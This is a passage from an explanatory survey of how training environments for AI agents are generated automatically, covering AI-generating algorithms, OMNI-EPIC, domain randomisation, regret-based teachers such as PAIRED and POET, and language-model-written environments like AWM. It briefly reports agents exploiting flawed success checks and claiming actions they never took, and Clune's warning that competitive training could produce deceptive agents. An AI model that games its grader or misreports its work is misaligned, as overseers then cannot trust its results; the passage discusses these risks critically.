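If designers' assumptions limit agents, designers could let an algorithm make more of the choices. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) argues for AI-generating algorithms, which would create an agent's training environments, its learning method and the structure of its neural network.

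Clune starts from the history of computer vision. For years researchers specified by hand the edges and textures a program should look for, but from around 2012 networks that learned their own features performed better. He expects training environments to change in the same way. A generally intelligent agent would need a vast range of environments, in an order that suits its progress. People have limited time and intelligence to create them, and a limited understanding of what each agent needs next. Having agents compete with one another is not enough, because no amount of practice at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. Evolution, by contrast, kept creating new challenges and eventually produced human intelligence without anyone designing a curriculum.

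One of his experiments suggests that people also have poor intuitions about what training material should look like. His team trained a network to produce training images for a second network learning to recognise handwritten digits. A person would not have recognised the images as digits, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real handwritten digits.

People still chose the goal in that experiment, which was for the network to recognise digits. They also set the limits of the search. POET, an obstacle-course generator that Clune helped to develop, can vary the gaps and stumps but can't create a door. He proposes a generator that could in principle produce any environment, but recognises that so large a space might be impossible to search. He therefore considers reintroducing a human assumption by restricting the generator to simulators with real-world physics,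 which would also make the agent's skills more relevant to people.

Every generator also needs an objective, and Clune says he does not know what it should be. The one he prefers favours environments where the agent still has something to learn and where experience of earlier environments helps it learn faster. This objective is a person's theory of what makes an environment worthwhile, and a mistaken theory could have serious effects. Clune warns that a system built around ruthless competition might produce agents disposed to violence or deception, even if its designer did not intend this.

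Novelty alone makes a poor objective. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) notes that the set of real numbers is endless but probably uninteresting to most people. He agrees with Clune that fixing the task in advance limits how general an agent can become. He has tested his own methods only on limited kinds of task, and leaves open how to represent every possible task. He suggests that one way is to use a language model trained on large collections of code to approximate the space of all environments that a program can express. Such a model would be most likely to propose the kinds of program that people already write.

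Clune makes a good case that algorithms can produce more environments than people can and match them more closely to an agent's progress. His claim that this frees the agent from human limits is weaker, because the people who write the objective and the people whose text trained the generator still influence what the agent learns.

### How OMNI-EPIC chooses new tasks

Clune later worked on *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a system that uses human preferences deliberately. It uses language models to generate tasks for a simulated robot, aiming for tasks that are both learnable and interesting. A robot could practise kicking a ball into a goal from thousands of slightly different positions, for example, and each would count as a new task but be worth little. Earlier attempts to define interest with a formula failed once an algorithm optimised for it. *OMNI-EPIC* instead relies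 on a language model's judgement because, Faldor and colleagues argue, the model has learned from its training text what people tend to find interesting.

The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions supplied by the researchers. To create a new task, it picks an archived one at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including some that the robot failed. A language model uses these to propose a task that should be both learnable and interesting. The model then writes the task as code, including the objects, the rewards and a check for success.

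Next, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. If not, the system discards it. The system therefore selects for interest twice, when the model proposes a task and when it reviews one. The review is useful because the archive is too large for the model to read in full when it proposes a task, and because judging an idea is often easier than having one.

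If the task passes review, the robot trains on it, usually starting from skills it learned on a similar task. If the robot succeeds, the system adds the task to the archive. If it fails, the model revises the task and the robot tries again, up to a set limit, after which the system archives the task as failed. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the review rejected one as uninteresting. When the robot could not get through an obstacle course, the system produced an easier one with fewer obstacles.

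Faldor and colleagues tested how much the judgement of interest matters by removing it from both steps. Without it, the system produced a significantly narrower range of tasks. They measured the range by placing tasks on a map according to how similar their descriptions and code were, then counting the squares they occupied. They ran each version three times and assumed that the robot would succeed at every task.

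In another comparison, the robot actually trained on the tasks, and the full system again scored highest on a measure that counts a task only if the robot learns it and a language model considers it interesting. This measure favours a system that has already used a language model to remove uninteresting tasks. The map of tasks is better evidence of variety, but neither shows whether the tasks are useful practice for anything outside the simulator. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and did not test how well its skills carried over to other tasks.

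Human choices remain throughout the system. People selected the physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions, such as turning and jumping. They also wrote the instructions to generate interesting tasks. Many of the generated tasks are familiar, such as kicking balls into goals, crossing bridges and fetching objects. The language model's training text may explain this, but so could the three starting tasks and the limits of the simulator. Separating these influences would require running the system with different models and starting tasks.

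Choosing tasks because they are interesting would probably cause more trouble in the refund shop. People write far more about elaborate frauds than about customers who want to know where their parcel is, so a model that looks for interesting cases may well produce too many frauds. The review would make this worse by rejecting near-repeats, which make up most of a support desk's work. Real frequencies would have to come from the shop's records, because how interesting a case is doesn't show how often it occurs.

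The system also leaves the definition of success to a language model. In one task, the robot has to start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes. The model's check passes if any domino is moving downwards at more than 0.1 metres per second, so knocking over only the last one would count. Faldor and colleagues keep such checks separate from the rewards, which makes the robot less likely to learn to exploit them. But if a check passes wrongly, the archive still gains a skill that the robot doesn't have, and the model may build later tasks on it. In a study with 50 participants, the participants' judgements matched the checks' results 72.7 per cent of the time.

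### Auditing the choices

A bias audit begins with a list of the choices that could have gone another way. People who know an environment well can find these hard to see, and published descriptions may not help. Park and colleagues complain that many papers describe the finished environment without giving a procedure that others could repeat for a new task. An auditor should therefore ask what the builders tried and rejected, as well as what they kept. For the refund shop, the list might look like this:

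| Choice | A variation to try | A real record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Work included | Add routine questions and angry complaints | The mix of requests in the support log |
| Observations | Hide or delay one field | What employees see on their screens |
| Actions | Add or remove one tool | The steps employees take, including phone calls |
| Start and end of an episode | Begin halfway through a case, or double the turn limit | How long cases stay open and how many reopen |
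| Partial credit | Score only the final result | Whether cases that earned most of the credit ended well |
| Disturbances | Change the customers' scripts and make some tools fail | Error logs and confirmed frauds |
| Success | Have someone else write the grader | Complaints and reversals after "successful" cases |

The quickest check is to change a trained agent's environment. If the agent's performance drops sharply when one field is removed, it depends on that field. To find out how the design choice affected learning, the team has to train new agents with and without it and compare them in the same test environment.

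Hicks and colleagues recommend several training runs with different random seeds, because results can vary by chance. At five runs per version, testing the original environment and seven versions with one change each takes 40 runs. Testing all 21 pairs of changes would add 105. Few teams will want to do that many runs, so it makes sense to concentrate on pairs that are likely to interact, such as rewards and observations.

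A comparison with real records should cover the agent's actions as well as its score. For network defence, Hicks and colleagues suggest tracking which machines come under attack, where on the network the agent acts, and how often it uses each action. In the shop, the equivalent would be tracking how often the agent refuses a request, asks a question or passes a case to a person. A large difference between the agent's behaviour and that of experienced employees needs an explanation, although the agent is not necessarily at fault. The records are also incomplete, since a support log leaves out customers who gave up before reaching anyone.

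The team should also test the agent in an environment that other people built. Surge AI did this when it tested its CoreCraft-trained model in τ²-bench's shop. Outsiders can also discover assumptions by trying to adapt an environment to a new purpose. Cyberwheel's developers first tried to extend CybORG, a widely used network-defence simulator. Among other problems, they found the network's layout hard to change and the attacker's behaviour inadequate, so they built Cyberwheel instead.

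A good result in a second environment is weaker evidence if both teams made the same assumptions, for instance by using the same language model to play the customers. An agent may also do badly there only because the tools have unfamiliar names or formats. Before attributing a bad result to the training environment, the team can translate the new tools into the format the agent knows and rerun the test.

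## Letting an algorithm tune a simulator that people built

Many of the choices in such an audit are numbers, like a floor's friction or the share of tool calls that fail. People rarely know the right values, which may vary between robots or from day to day. An algorithm can set these numbers while people keep control of the simulator, the agent's actions and the grader.

In domain randomisation, people choose a range for each uncertain setting, and the simulator draws values from it at random. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise among the settings usually randomised for robots. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplied the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3. An agent that succeeds across the whole range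 has a good chance of succeeding with the real joints if their true values lie in or near that range.

Randomising a simulator's appearance can matter even more. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network on rendered images to estimate how a cube was lying in the hand. Without random lighting, colours and camera angles, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With this randomisation, the error rose to 6.5 degrees in simulation but fell to 7.8 degrees on real images.

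### How wide to make a range

A range that is too narrow may not include the real robot, while one that is too wide makes the agent overly cautious, because an agent that can't tell whether the floor is ice or rubber has to walk in a way that is safe on both. In the refund shop, an agent that trained with half of all tool calls failing might check every refund three times. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports both effects in a walking humanoid. Its forward speed missed the target by 0.35 metres per second after training with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones, and 0.20 with ranges the researchers had tuned to balance robustness and accuracy.

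Drawing each parameter independently from its own range can also produce impossible combinations. If a simulator draws a robot's mass and its resistance to turning separately, it will sometimes produce a heavy robot that spins as easily as a light one. Training on such robots can teach the agent to ignore the relationship between the two, which it could have relied on.

Widening a range to cover the conditions of use does not always improve results. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths on several simulated tasks. The two widest ranges overlapped with the test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. In a task where a finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well even though the test conditions lay entirely outside it.

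This may be partly because some ranges are hard to learn from. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a simulated runner trained on friction values from 0.1 to 0.9 did worse than one trained against an adversary, even when both were tested on those values. But with a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust runner. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar problem with random backgrounds. Agents learned more slowly on a small set of variations and reached lower scores on a large one.

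Vuong, Vikram and colleagues observed in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) that researchers tuned randomization ranges by hand, without a clear method. When transfer fails, according to *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), researchers adjust the ranges by trial and error, often without learning why it failed. Measurements of the real system can narrow the ranges, but some uncertainty always remains.

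The same decisions arise for agents that use software. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomisation to these agents, using garbled text instead of sensor noise, temporary service errors instead of faulty motors, and irrelevant tools instead of clutter. People still have to choose settings such as how garbled the text should be.

### Ranges that widen with success

OpenAI's team automated that decision for its robot hand. Its method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single value for each parameter, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, and widens the ranges as the agent improves:

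1. The algorithm picks one parameter and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws all the others at random.
2. The agent attempts the task, and the algorithm stores the score under that end of that range.
3. Once it has enough scores for that end, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the end inwards.
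4. Between these tests, the agent trains on levels with every parameter drawn from its current range.

To track progress, the team used the average logarithm of the ranges' widths,

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of range $i$. An increase of 0.27 in $H$, for example, means that a typical range has become about 31 per cent wider.

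The team compared this method with manually set ranges on two tasks. The hand turns a plain block to a series of target positions in one task, and turns and flips a Rubik's cube in the other. Each score is the average number of steps completed in a row, up to 50, and the robot scores come from ten trials per agent.

| How the ranges were set | Block, simulation | Block, real robot | Cube, real robot |
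|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatically, similar training | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Automatically, best long run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 |

In simulation, the agent with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher, partly because the simulated test used the ranges it had trained on. On the robot, it managed about a fifth as many steps as the other agent, so choosing by simulated score would have meant picking the agent that did worse on the robot.

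The comparison understates how well hand-tuning can work, because the hand-set ranges were out of date. The team had spent months tuning them for an earlier version of the robot, where an agent trained with them averaged 18.8 steps. The same agent averaged 4.0 on the changed robot. The results therefore show that automatic widening can cope with new hardware without fresh tuning by people, but not that it beats freshly tuned ranges. The best long runs did pass the old record, but they trained for much longer and at a larger scale. Cube training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the team also kept changing the simulator and the network along the way.

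Solving a thoroughly scrambled cube takes 43 steps. The best agent completed all 43 in two of ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the position of each face. It never completed all 43 with cameras alone.

The agent's memory apparently kept the wide ranges from making it overly cautious. In simulation, the first flip of a cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team wiped the agent's memory partway through, the next flip was slow again. The agent was evidently learning how its particular cube behaved and adjusting to it. An agent without memory would have needed one way of moving that suited every cube.

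Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. The team trained other agents from scratch with fixed ranges of four different widths, and those with wider ranges took longer to learn. The agent whose ranges widened as it improved reached a high score sooner than any of them. OpenAI adds in its announcement that the task stays challenging throughout, so the agent always has more to learn.

Later projects often keep the gradual start and drop the rest. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a single number between 0 and 1 scales all the ranges at once. The number rises by 0.01 when the robot finishes an episode without falling and stays close to the requested speed, and otherwise drops by 0.01. When it reaches 1, the ranges are at the maximum widths that people chose in advance.

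A maximum is useful because an agent's success in simulation doesn't show that a value is realistic. Automatic widening continues as long as the agent succeeds, and it may succeed under conditions that don't exist anywhere on Earth.

### Asking a language model for the ranges

People use common sense about the physical world when they set ranges, and a language model has learned some of this from text. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 set the ranges for a four-legged robot that had to walk at 2 metres per second. The method builds on Eureka, which Park and colleagues also used to write reward code, and adds an instruction to make the movements safe.

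The algorithm then tests the agent from this stage while changing one physical parameter at a time, and records the lowest and highest values at which the agent still succeeds. It gives these limits to GPT-4, which picks the parameters to randomise and chooses a narrower range for each. For bounciness, for example, GPT-4 chose the lower half of the permitted range and explained that the task did not involve bouncing. Ma and colleagues sampled 16 such sets of ranges, trained agents with each set, and tested all the agents on the robot.

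They then kept GPT-4's reward code fixed and varied only the ranges:

| Source of the ranges | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No randomisation | 1.21 |
| Human designers | 1.35 |
| The full limits found by the probe | 1.43 |
| Random choices within those limits | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 within those limits, average of 16 sets | 1.66 |
| GPT-4 within those limits, best set | 1.83 |
| GPT-4 without the limits | 0.09 |

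The average of 1.66 is the fairer figure to compare with the human designers' 1.35, since finding the best set took real trials of all 16. But the human designers had chosen their ranges for a different reward, and their complete design, with that reward, reached 1.32.

The bottom row shows how much GPT-4 depended on the probe. Without it, 15 of the 16 agents moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many set off the robot's power protection. But the probe's limits were too loose to use directly. They allowed friction values from 0 up to 10, which is far above the grip of rubber on dry concrete, and agents that trained on the full limits pushed too hard with their legs. The probe also changes only one parameter at a time, so it can't detect when two individually harmless values are impossible in combination.

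Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to use simulation to pick the best of the 16 agents, because each had trained on different ranges. The ranges also stay fixed during training. *DexSim2Real* (2026) adds a feedback loop. A model that handles both images and text rates how realistic the simulator's pictures look, and an optimiser uses the ratings to adjust the ranges. This should help with lighting and textures, but friction and motor delay are harder to judge from a picture.

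### A teacher that picks the levels

All these methods set the width of the ranges and then draw most training levels from them at random, which works poorly when useful levels are rare. An algorithm that scatters walls at random will seldom produce a maze with one long, winding route, and Jiang notes that the odds get worse as the number of parameters grows.

Unsupervised environment design replaces the random draw with an algorithm, called the teacher, that chooses levels for the agent, called the student. Dennis and colleagues introduced the term in the paper with the warehouse robot. The teacher picks a setting $\theta$ of the simulator's free parameters, the student trains on the resulting level, and the student's results influence the teacher's next choice.

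The teacher needs some measure of a useful level. Suppose it can choose among three mazes, and a rival agent has also tried each of them:

| Maze | Rival's score | Student's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed exit (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room (easy) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A random teacher picks each maze a third of the time, so two thirds of the training is wasted. A worst-case teacher always picks the maze with the sealed exit, because the student scores lowest there, but the student can't learn anything from it. A teacher that maximizes the difference between the rival's score and the student's picks the maze with the long detour, which the rival has solved but the student hasn't yet mastered.

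The difference is an estimate of regret. If $U(\theta, \pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} U(\theta, \pi') - U(\theta, \pi)$$

Nobody knows the best achievable score for a level that an algorithm has just generated, so the rival's score is used instead.

A teacher that maximises regret also gives the student a sensible overall goal. If neither of them can improve any further against the other, the student has reached a policy that solves

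$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\;\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi)$$

which means that its largest shortfall on any level is as small as possible. That is a demanding kind of robustness, although real training runs may never settle at such a point.

### From a rival agent to edited levels

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A generator builds levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt each one. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase the antagonist's lead in score over the protagonist, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. As the protagonist catches up on one kind of level, the generator has to find another. Dennis and colleagues reported that protagonists trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case levels.

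The arrangement can fail when the two agents merely behave differently. Jiang used PAIRED to generate tracks for a simulated racing car and found that it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The estimated regret was high, but an agent could learn little from these tracks.

Prioritised level replay, which Jiang helped to develop, takes its levels from an ordinary random generator instead of a trained one, and has no rival. The algorithm keeps a list of the levels the student has tried, and at each turn it either draws a new level or replays an old one. It is more likely to replay levels where the student seems to have most left to learn, and levels it has not replayed for a long time, because its estimates for those may be out of date.

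The algorithm uses the student's own predictions to judge what the student has left to learn. Many reinforcement learning agents include a second network that predicts the agent's future score. When the student scores higher on a level than predicted, it probably hasn't mastered that level yet, so the algorithm uses the excess over the prediction as a rough measure of regret.

Procgen is a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Compared with random sampling, replay significantly reduced the gap between scores on training levels and new levels in 7 of the games, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images the agent sees. On the racing tracks, a refined version of the algorithm selected the most challenging random tracks, which looked more like real circuits such as the Nürburgring.

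Replay can only select from the levels that the random generator produces. ACCEL, also in Jiang's thesis, edits levels as well as replaying them. It starts with simple levels and stores those with high estimated regret. After the student has practised on a stored level, ACCEL makes a small change to it, such as adding a wall, and stores the new level if its estimated regret is high. Repeated edits turned nearly empty grids into elaborate mazes and flat ground into rough terrain, although the algorithm had no rule for making levels more complex.

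POET, the obstacle-course generator mentioned earlier, reached complex levels by a different route. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, gave each course its own two-legged walker and kept up to 20 pairs at a time, starting from flat ground. When a walker scored 200 or more, POET could alter its course at random, for example by widening the gaps. It accepted a new course only if a walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, to rule out hopeless or trivial ones, and it gave priority to unusual courses. The walkers trained separately, but POET periodically tested each one on the other courses and replaced a course's walker if another did better there.

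Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved at 230 points. When they trained new walkers directly on three hard courses that POET had solved, the best of five attempts at each scored between 14 and 40. These walkers stopped at the first serious obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling. Gradually raising the difficulty towards a chosen course often worked for moderately hard courses but not for the hardest. POET didn't solve any of the hardest courses either when the researchers turned off the exchange of walkers.

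One exchange shows why swapping walkers between courses helped. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it on a course with stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

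POET had already solved every target course in these comparisons, which gives it an advantage. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. POET also produces a collection of specialists, whereas PAIRED, replay and ACCEL aim for one agent that can handle any level.

### What the teacher misses

Suppose a fourth maze has a hidden switch that opens the exit. A perfect agent would score 0.9, but the student and the rival both score 0. The true regret is 0.9, but the estimate is 0, the same as for the maze with the sealed exit. Nothing in the estimate favors choosing this maze, although it may teach a skill that the student lacks. Partial credit makes such cases less common, because a walker that gets halfway along a course scores more than one that falls immediately.

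The estimate can also stay high when there is nothing more to learn. In the earlier example, customers claim that a parcel never arrived, and no log in the shop shows who is lying. The best policy pays on a level with an honest customer and refuses on a level with a liar. The agent can't tell these levels apart, so it will have high regret on one of them whatever it does. A teacher that selects levels for high regret can keep choosing these over others that the agent could still learn from.

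In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) found signs of a similar problem in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics puzzles. They measured how much a student could learn from a level by $p(1-p)$, as Zhang does for tasks. In the most complex puzzles, prioritised level replay kept giving high priority to levels that the student hardly ever solved. They did not establish whether those levels were impossible to learn or the student had become worse at learning.

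Better estimates would not remove the simulator's limits. In POET, Wang and colleagues set the size of each change and a maximum for each obstacle, and decided what counted as a good walk. Within such limits, a teacher's choices can also distort how often each kind of level appears.

### Comparing teachers with random levels

A teacher's value depends on how much it improves on random levels from the same simulator. Replay's clear gains in 7 of the 16 Procgen games are encouraging, but the other nine showed no clear gain. In Kinetix, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared replay with domain randomisation over two billion steps of experience, with five runs of each. The agents trained with replay scored higher.

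They also showed more signs of strain. Their parameter updates were larger, their internal representations of different situations became more alike, and their predictions ranked outcomes from good to bad less accurately. A teacher that relies on those predictions may then choose worse levels, which could strain the student further. The comparison can't show that replay caused the strain.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed only the learning algorithm to test whether the student was holding back the curriculum. One change limited the size of the network's parameters. The other had the network predict the probability of each range of scores instead of a single expected score. Together, the changes improved results with replay, ACCEL, and SFL, a method that selects levels by $p(1-p)$. They also improved results with plain domain randomisation, so the benefit did not require an adaptive teacher.

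The results also depended on how long training lasted. On the simplest puzzles, the unmodified student's score fell when training with replay continued from two billion to five billion steps, while the stabilised student kept improving. A comparison between two teachers could therefore turn out differently depending on when training stops. The evidence comes from one simulator and one learning algorithm, and the benefit of stabilising the student varied in size between teachers.

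The choice of test levels can also affect the result. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* that researchers had tested PAIRED, replay and ACCEL on levels designed by people, which may not show everything an agent can do. They had an algorithm search for mazes that varied in number of walls and in how far a trained ACCEL agent travelled, including mazes where the agent never reached the exit.

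The sensible baseline for a builder is domain randomisation with recently checked ranges, using the same stabilised learning algorithm and the same amount of training as the teacher. A teacher that can't beat this baseline on levels neither method has used adds complexity without any benefit.

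## Having language models write environments as code

A teacher algorithm can only choose among levels that its simulator allows. It can't add a tool or a new kind of record, but a language model that writes code can add both. *OMNI-EPIC* used such a model to create single tasks for a robot. Newer pipelines write whole applications, including the database, tools, tasks and graders.

Agent World Model (AWM), described in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is one of the largest of these projects. It produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. GPT-5 wrote each environment in advance as ordinary Python code with a database, so AWM contains no learned simulator, despite its name.

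### From a website's name to a working application

Wang and colleagues started with the names of 100 popular websites. A language model expanded these into 1,000 scenarios, short descriptions of applications such as an email service or a veterinary practice's booking system. The pipeline dropped news sites and other scenarios where people mostly read, because they give an agent few records to change. It also removed near-duplicates and capped common categories, such as online shops, to keep the scenarios varied.

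For each scenario, GPT-5 then worked in roughly the order a software team would:

1. It wrote ten tasks that a user might want done. Each task had to name specific products or people, and the agent had to be able to complete it through tools, without clicking around a page.
2. It designed a database with the tables those tasks needed and filled it with sample records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs a table of orders with a status column, and an order to cancel.
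3. It listed the tools with their inputs and outputs, and only then wrote their code. In early trials without such a list, environments with more than 30 tools often had inconsistent interfaces.
4. For each task, it wrote a function that compares the database before and after an attempt, along with a description of success and failure.

The pipeline ran the database and tool code during generation, and GPT-5 had up to five tries at fixing anything that crashed. The average environment had 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly 6 cents per task, whereas a task written by an expert commonly costs hundreds of dollars.

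A language model makes the final grading decision from the database comparison and a record of what the agent did. Wang and colleagues give examples of why it needs both. In one attempt, the agent achieved its goal without changing the database, so a function that looked only for a change would have marked the attempt as a failure. In another, a tool error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. The agent's tool calls all appeared to have worked, but the intended event was unchanged in the database.

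### What agents learned in AWM

To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues trained on 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 with the GRPO algorithm. Each training step covered 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so 1,024 copies of environments ran at once, each with its own database. During each parameter update, a background process set up the copies for the next step.

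They compared the results with two alternatives. In one, GPT-5 made up the tools' replies during training, using the same tasks and tools as AWM. The other used 191 coded environments that Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated with their pipeline, *EnvScaler*. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three outside benchmarks. MCP-Universe, the only one not described in earlier sections, uses real online services.

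| Benchmark | Before training | GPT-5 simulates the tools | EnvScaler | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| τ²-bench | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

The comparison with GPT-5's simulated replies is the most informative, because the tasks and tools were the same. AWM scored higher on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. EnvScaler did better than AWM on τ²-bench, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks EnvScaler was built from may overlap with that benchmark. A simpler explanation is that τ²-bench requires conversation with a customer, and only EnvScaler includes simulated users.

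Most of the gain on BFCLv3 came from easy items. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on items that need few tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on the hardest group. That is a little disappointing for environments meant to teach multi-step work. The model's score for recognising when no tool fits the request also fell, from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think this is because their training penalised attempts that didn't use tools.

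The ablations, in which they changed one part of the method at a time, show how much the result depends on things other than the environments. These are the scores for the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters:

| Version | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| Full method | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| Grading by code alone | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
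| Grading by a language model alone | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| Agent trained on its full history | 55.4 | 15.9 | 6.2 |

In the full method, the agent sees little more than its three most recent turns during training, because deployed agents often work with shortened histories too. When the researchers trained it on full histories in the same environments, almost all the gain disappeared. A poor result from training in a generated environment may therefore have little to do with the environment. The combined grader also gave the best results in the two larger models.

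The number of environments also mattered. Training the small model on only 10 environments made it much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further.

### Other places to start

Song and colleagues base their environments on existing collections of tasks. A language model guesses what kind of application each task belongs to and writes that application as a Python program. It then fills in the starting records and writes new tasks to suit them, whereas AWM writes the tasks first and then builds the database to fit them. The grader is a set of small functions that each check one condition in the final records, and the reward is the share of conditions met.

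*EnvScaler* also tests its tools more thoroughly than AWM does. One model makes 100 calls to the tools, including deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the tool's code and the resulting changes, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. The pipeline discards an environment if its pass rate is below 85 per cent.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a request in plain English, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty, into tasks for assistants like OpenClaw, which operate services such as email on a person's behalf. Most tasks reuse a library of imitation services, so the language model only has to write the instructions, the starting data and the scoring rules. The pipeline produced 1,040 tasks for $80. Li and colleagues used them as a benchmark, and propose using the same method to make training tasks that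 target an agent's weaknesses.

*ClawEnvKit*'s graders rely on a log that the services keep, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent. A language model judges qualities that the log can't show, such as how well the email reads. Its verdict can make up at most 55 per cent of the score. Li and colleagues say this keeps the majority of every score deterministic, but only a cap below 50 per cent would guarantee that.

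A pipeline for coding agents can start from software that people have already written. SWE-smith, which Li and colleagues cite as a precedent, plants bugs in code from GitHub and uses the projects' tests to filter the results. The original code serves as a known solution. Although the software is real, the planted bugs may be easier to find than bugs that survived review by the projects' own developers.

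### What code guarantees and what it doesn't

In a shop simulated in code, the database stores what has happened and a program calculates what happens next. As in τ-bench, the same action on the same records always has the same effect, unless the developers add random failures. This makes GRPO's comparisons fairer, because if 16 attempts start from identical records, differences in their scores come mostly from what the agent did. A developer who doubts a score can also replay the attempt and find the line of code responsible.

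But code applies an unrealistic rule just as consistently as a realistic one. A language model might give the shop a 30-day return period that starts on the day of the order, although the real shop counts from delivery. This mistake would not trigger an error message, and an agent trained there would learn to turn away customers who still qualify.

The generated applications are also more convenient than real ones. AWM's tools and tables exist because one of the ten tasks needs them, while a real company's software has grown over years and contains much that is irrelevant to any given request. AWM's agents are always logged in, so they get no direct practice in working out which records they are allowed to open. Wang and colleagues consider training in access control necessary before deployment.

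Bugs make some tasks impossible. Wang and colleagues had two language models review 100 environments from each collection. The models judged that bugs blocked 12 to 14 per cent of AWM's tasks and 47 to 57 per cent of EnvScaler's. These are only models' opinions, and the developers of one of the two pipelines collected them, but the difference is large. EnvScaler's result also shows the limits of its tool tests, because every tool can work properly in an application that lacks the record a task needs.

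The reviewers found at least one bug in at least roughly three quarters of AWM's environments. Only about 4 per cent of attempts hit an error during training, partly because many of the bugs involve unusual inputs. A bug that makes a tool record the wrong refund is more dangerous than one that makes it crash, because training carries on as normal and the mistake is harder to notice than a crash.

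### Automatic checks

Having people read 10,000 tasks carefully would cost more than 6 cents per task, so these pipelines rely on automatic checks. The cheapest is an execution test, in which a program starts the environment and calls its tools. This finds code that doesn't run, but it won't find a refund tool that credits the wrong amount unless the developer also specifies the correct amount.

A reference solution is a sequence of actions that completes the task and is accepted by the grader. It proves that the task is possible, at least according to the grader. For some websites, a program can find these solutions. In their survey of environment engineering, Li and colleagues describe AutoWebWorld, which models a website as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, so that a program can list the possible routes and check where they lead.

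A reference solution is a weak check because the same model often writes the task, the solution and the grader. If it wrongly counts the return period from the day of the order, it can repeat the mistake in all three, and they will still agree. Having a different model write the solution from the task description alone is a better test, and resembles the blind solve that human task writers use.

Attempts by several models give a rough idea of a task's difficulty, but they can't show that it is broken, because a model that rarely succeeds may fail all 16 attempts. In AWM, GPT-5.1 solved 36 per cent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63 per cent, and both failed on about 31 per cent. Wang and colleagues present the low pass rates as evidence that the tasks are challenging. Some surely are, but given the reviewers' estimates, others are probably impossible. Failed attempts are more informative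 when several models leave the shop's records in the same state and the grader rejects all of them, in which case the grader is worth checking.

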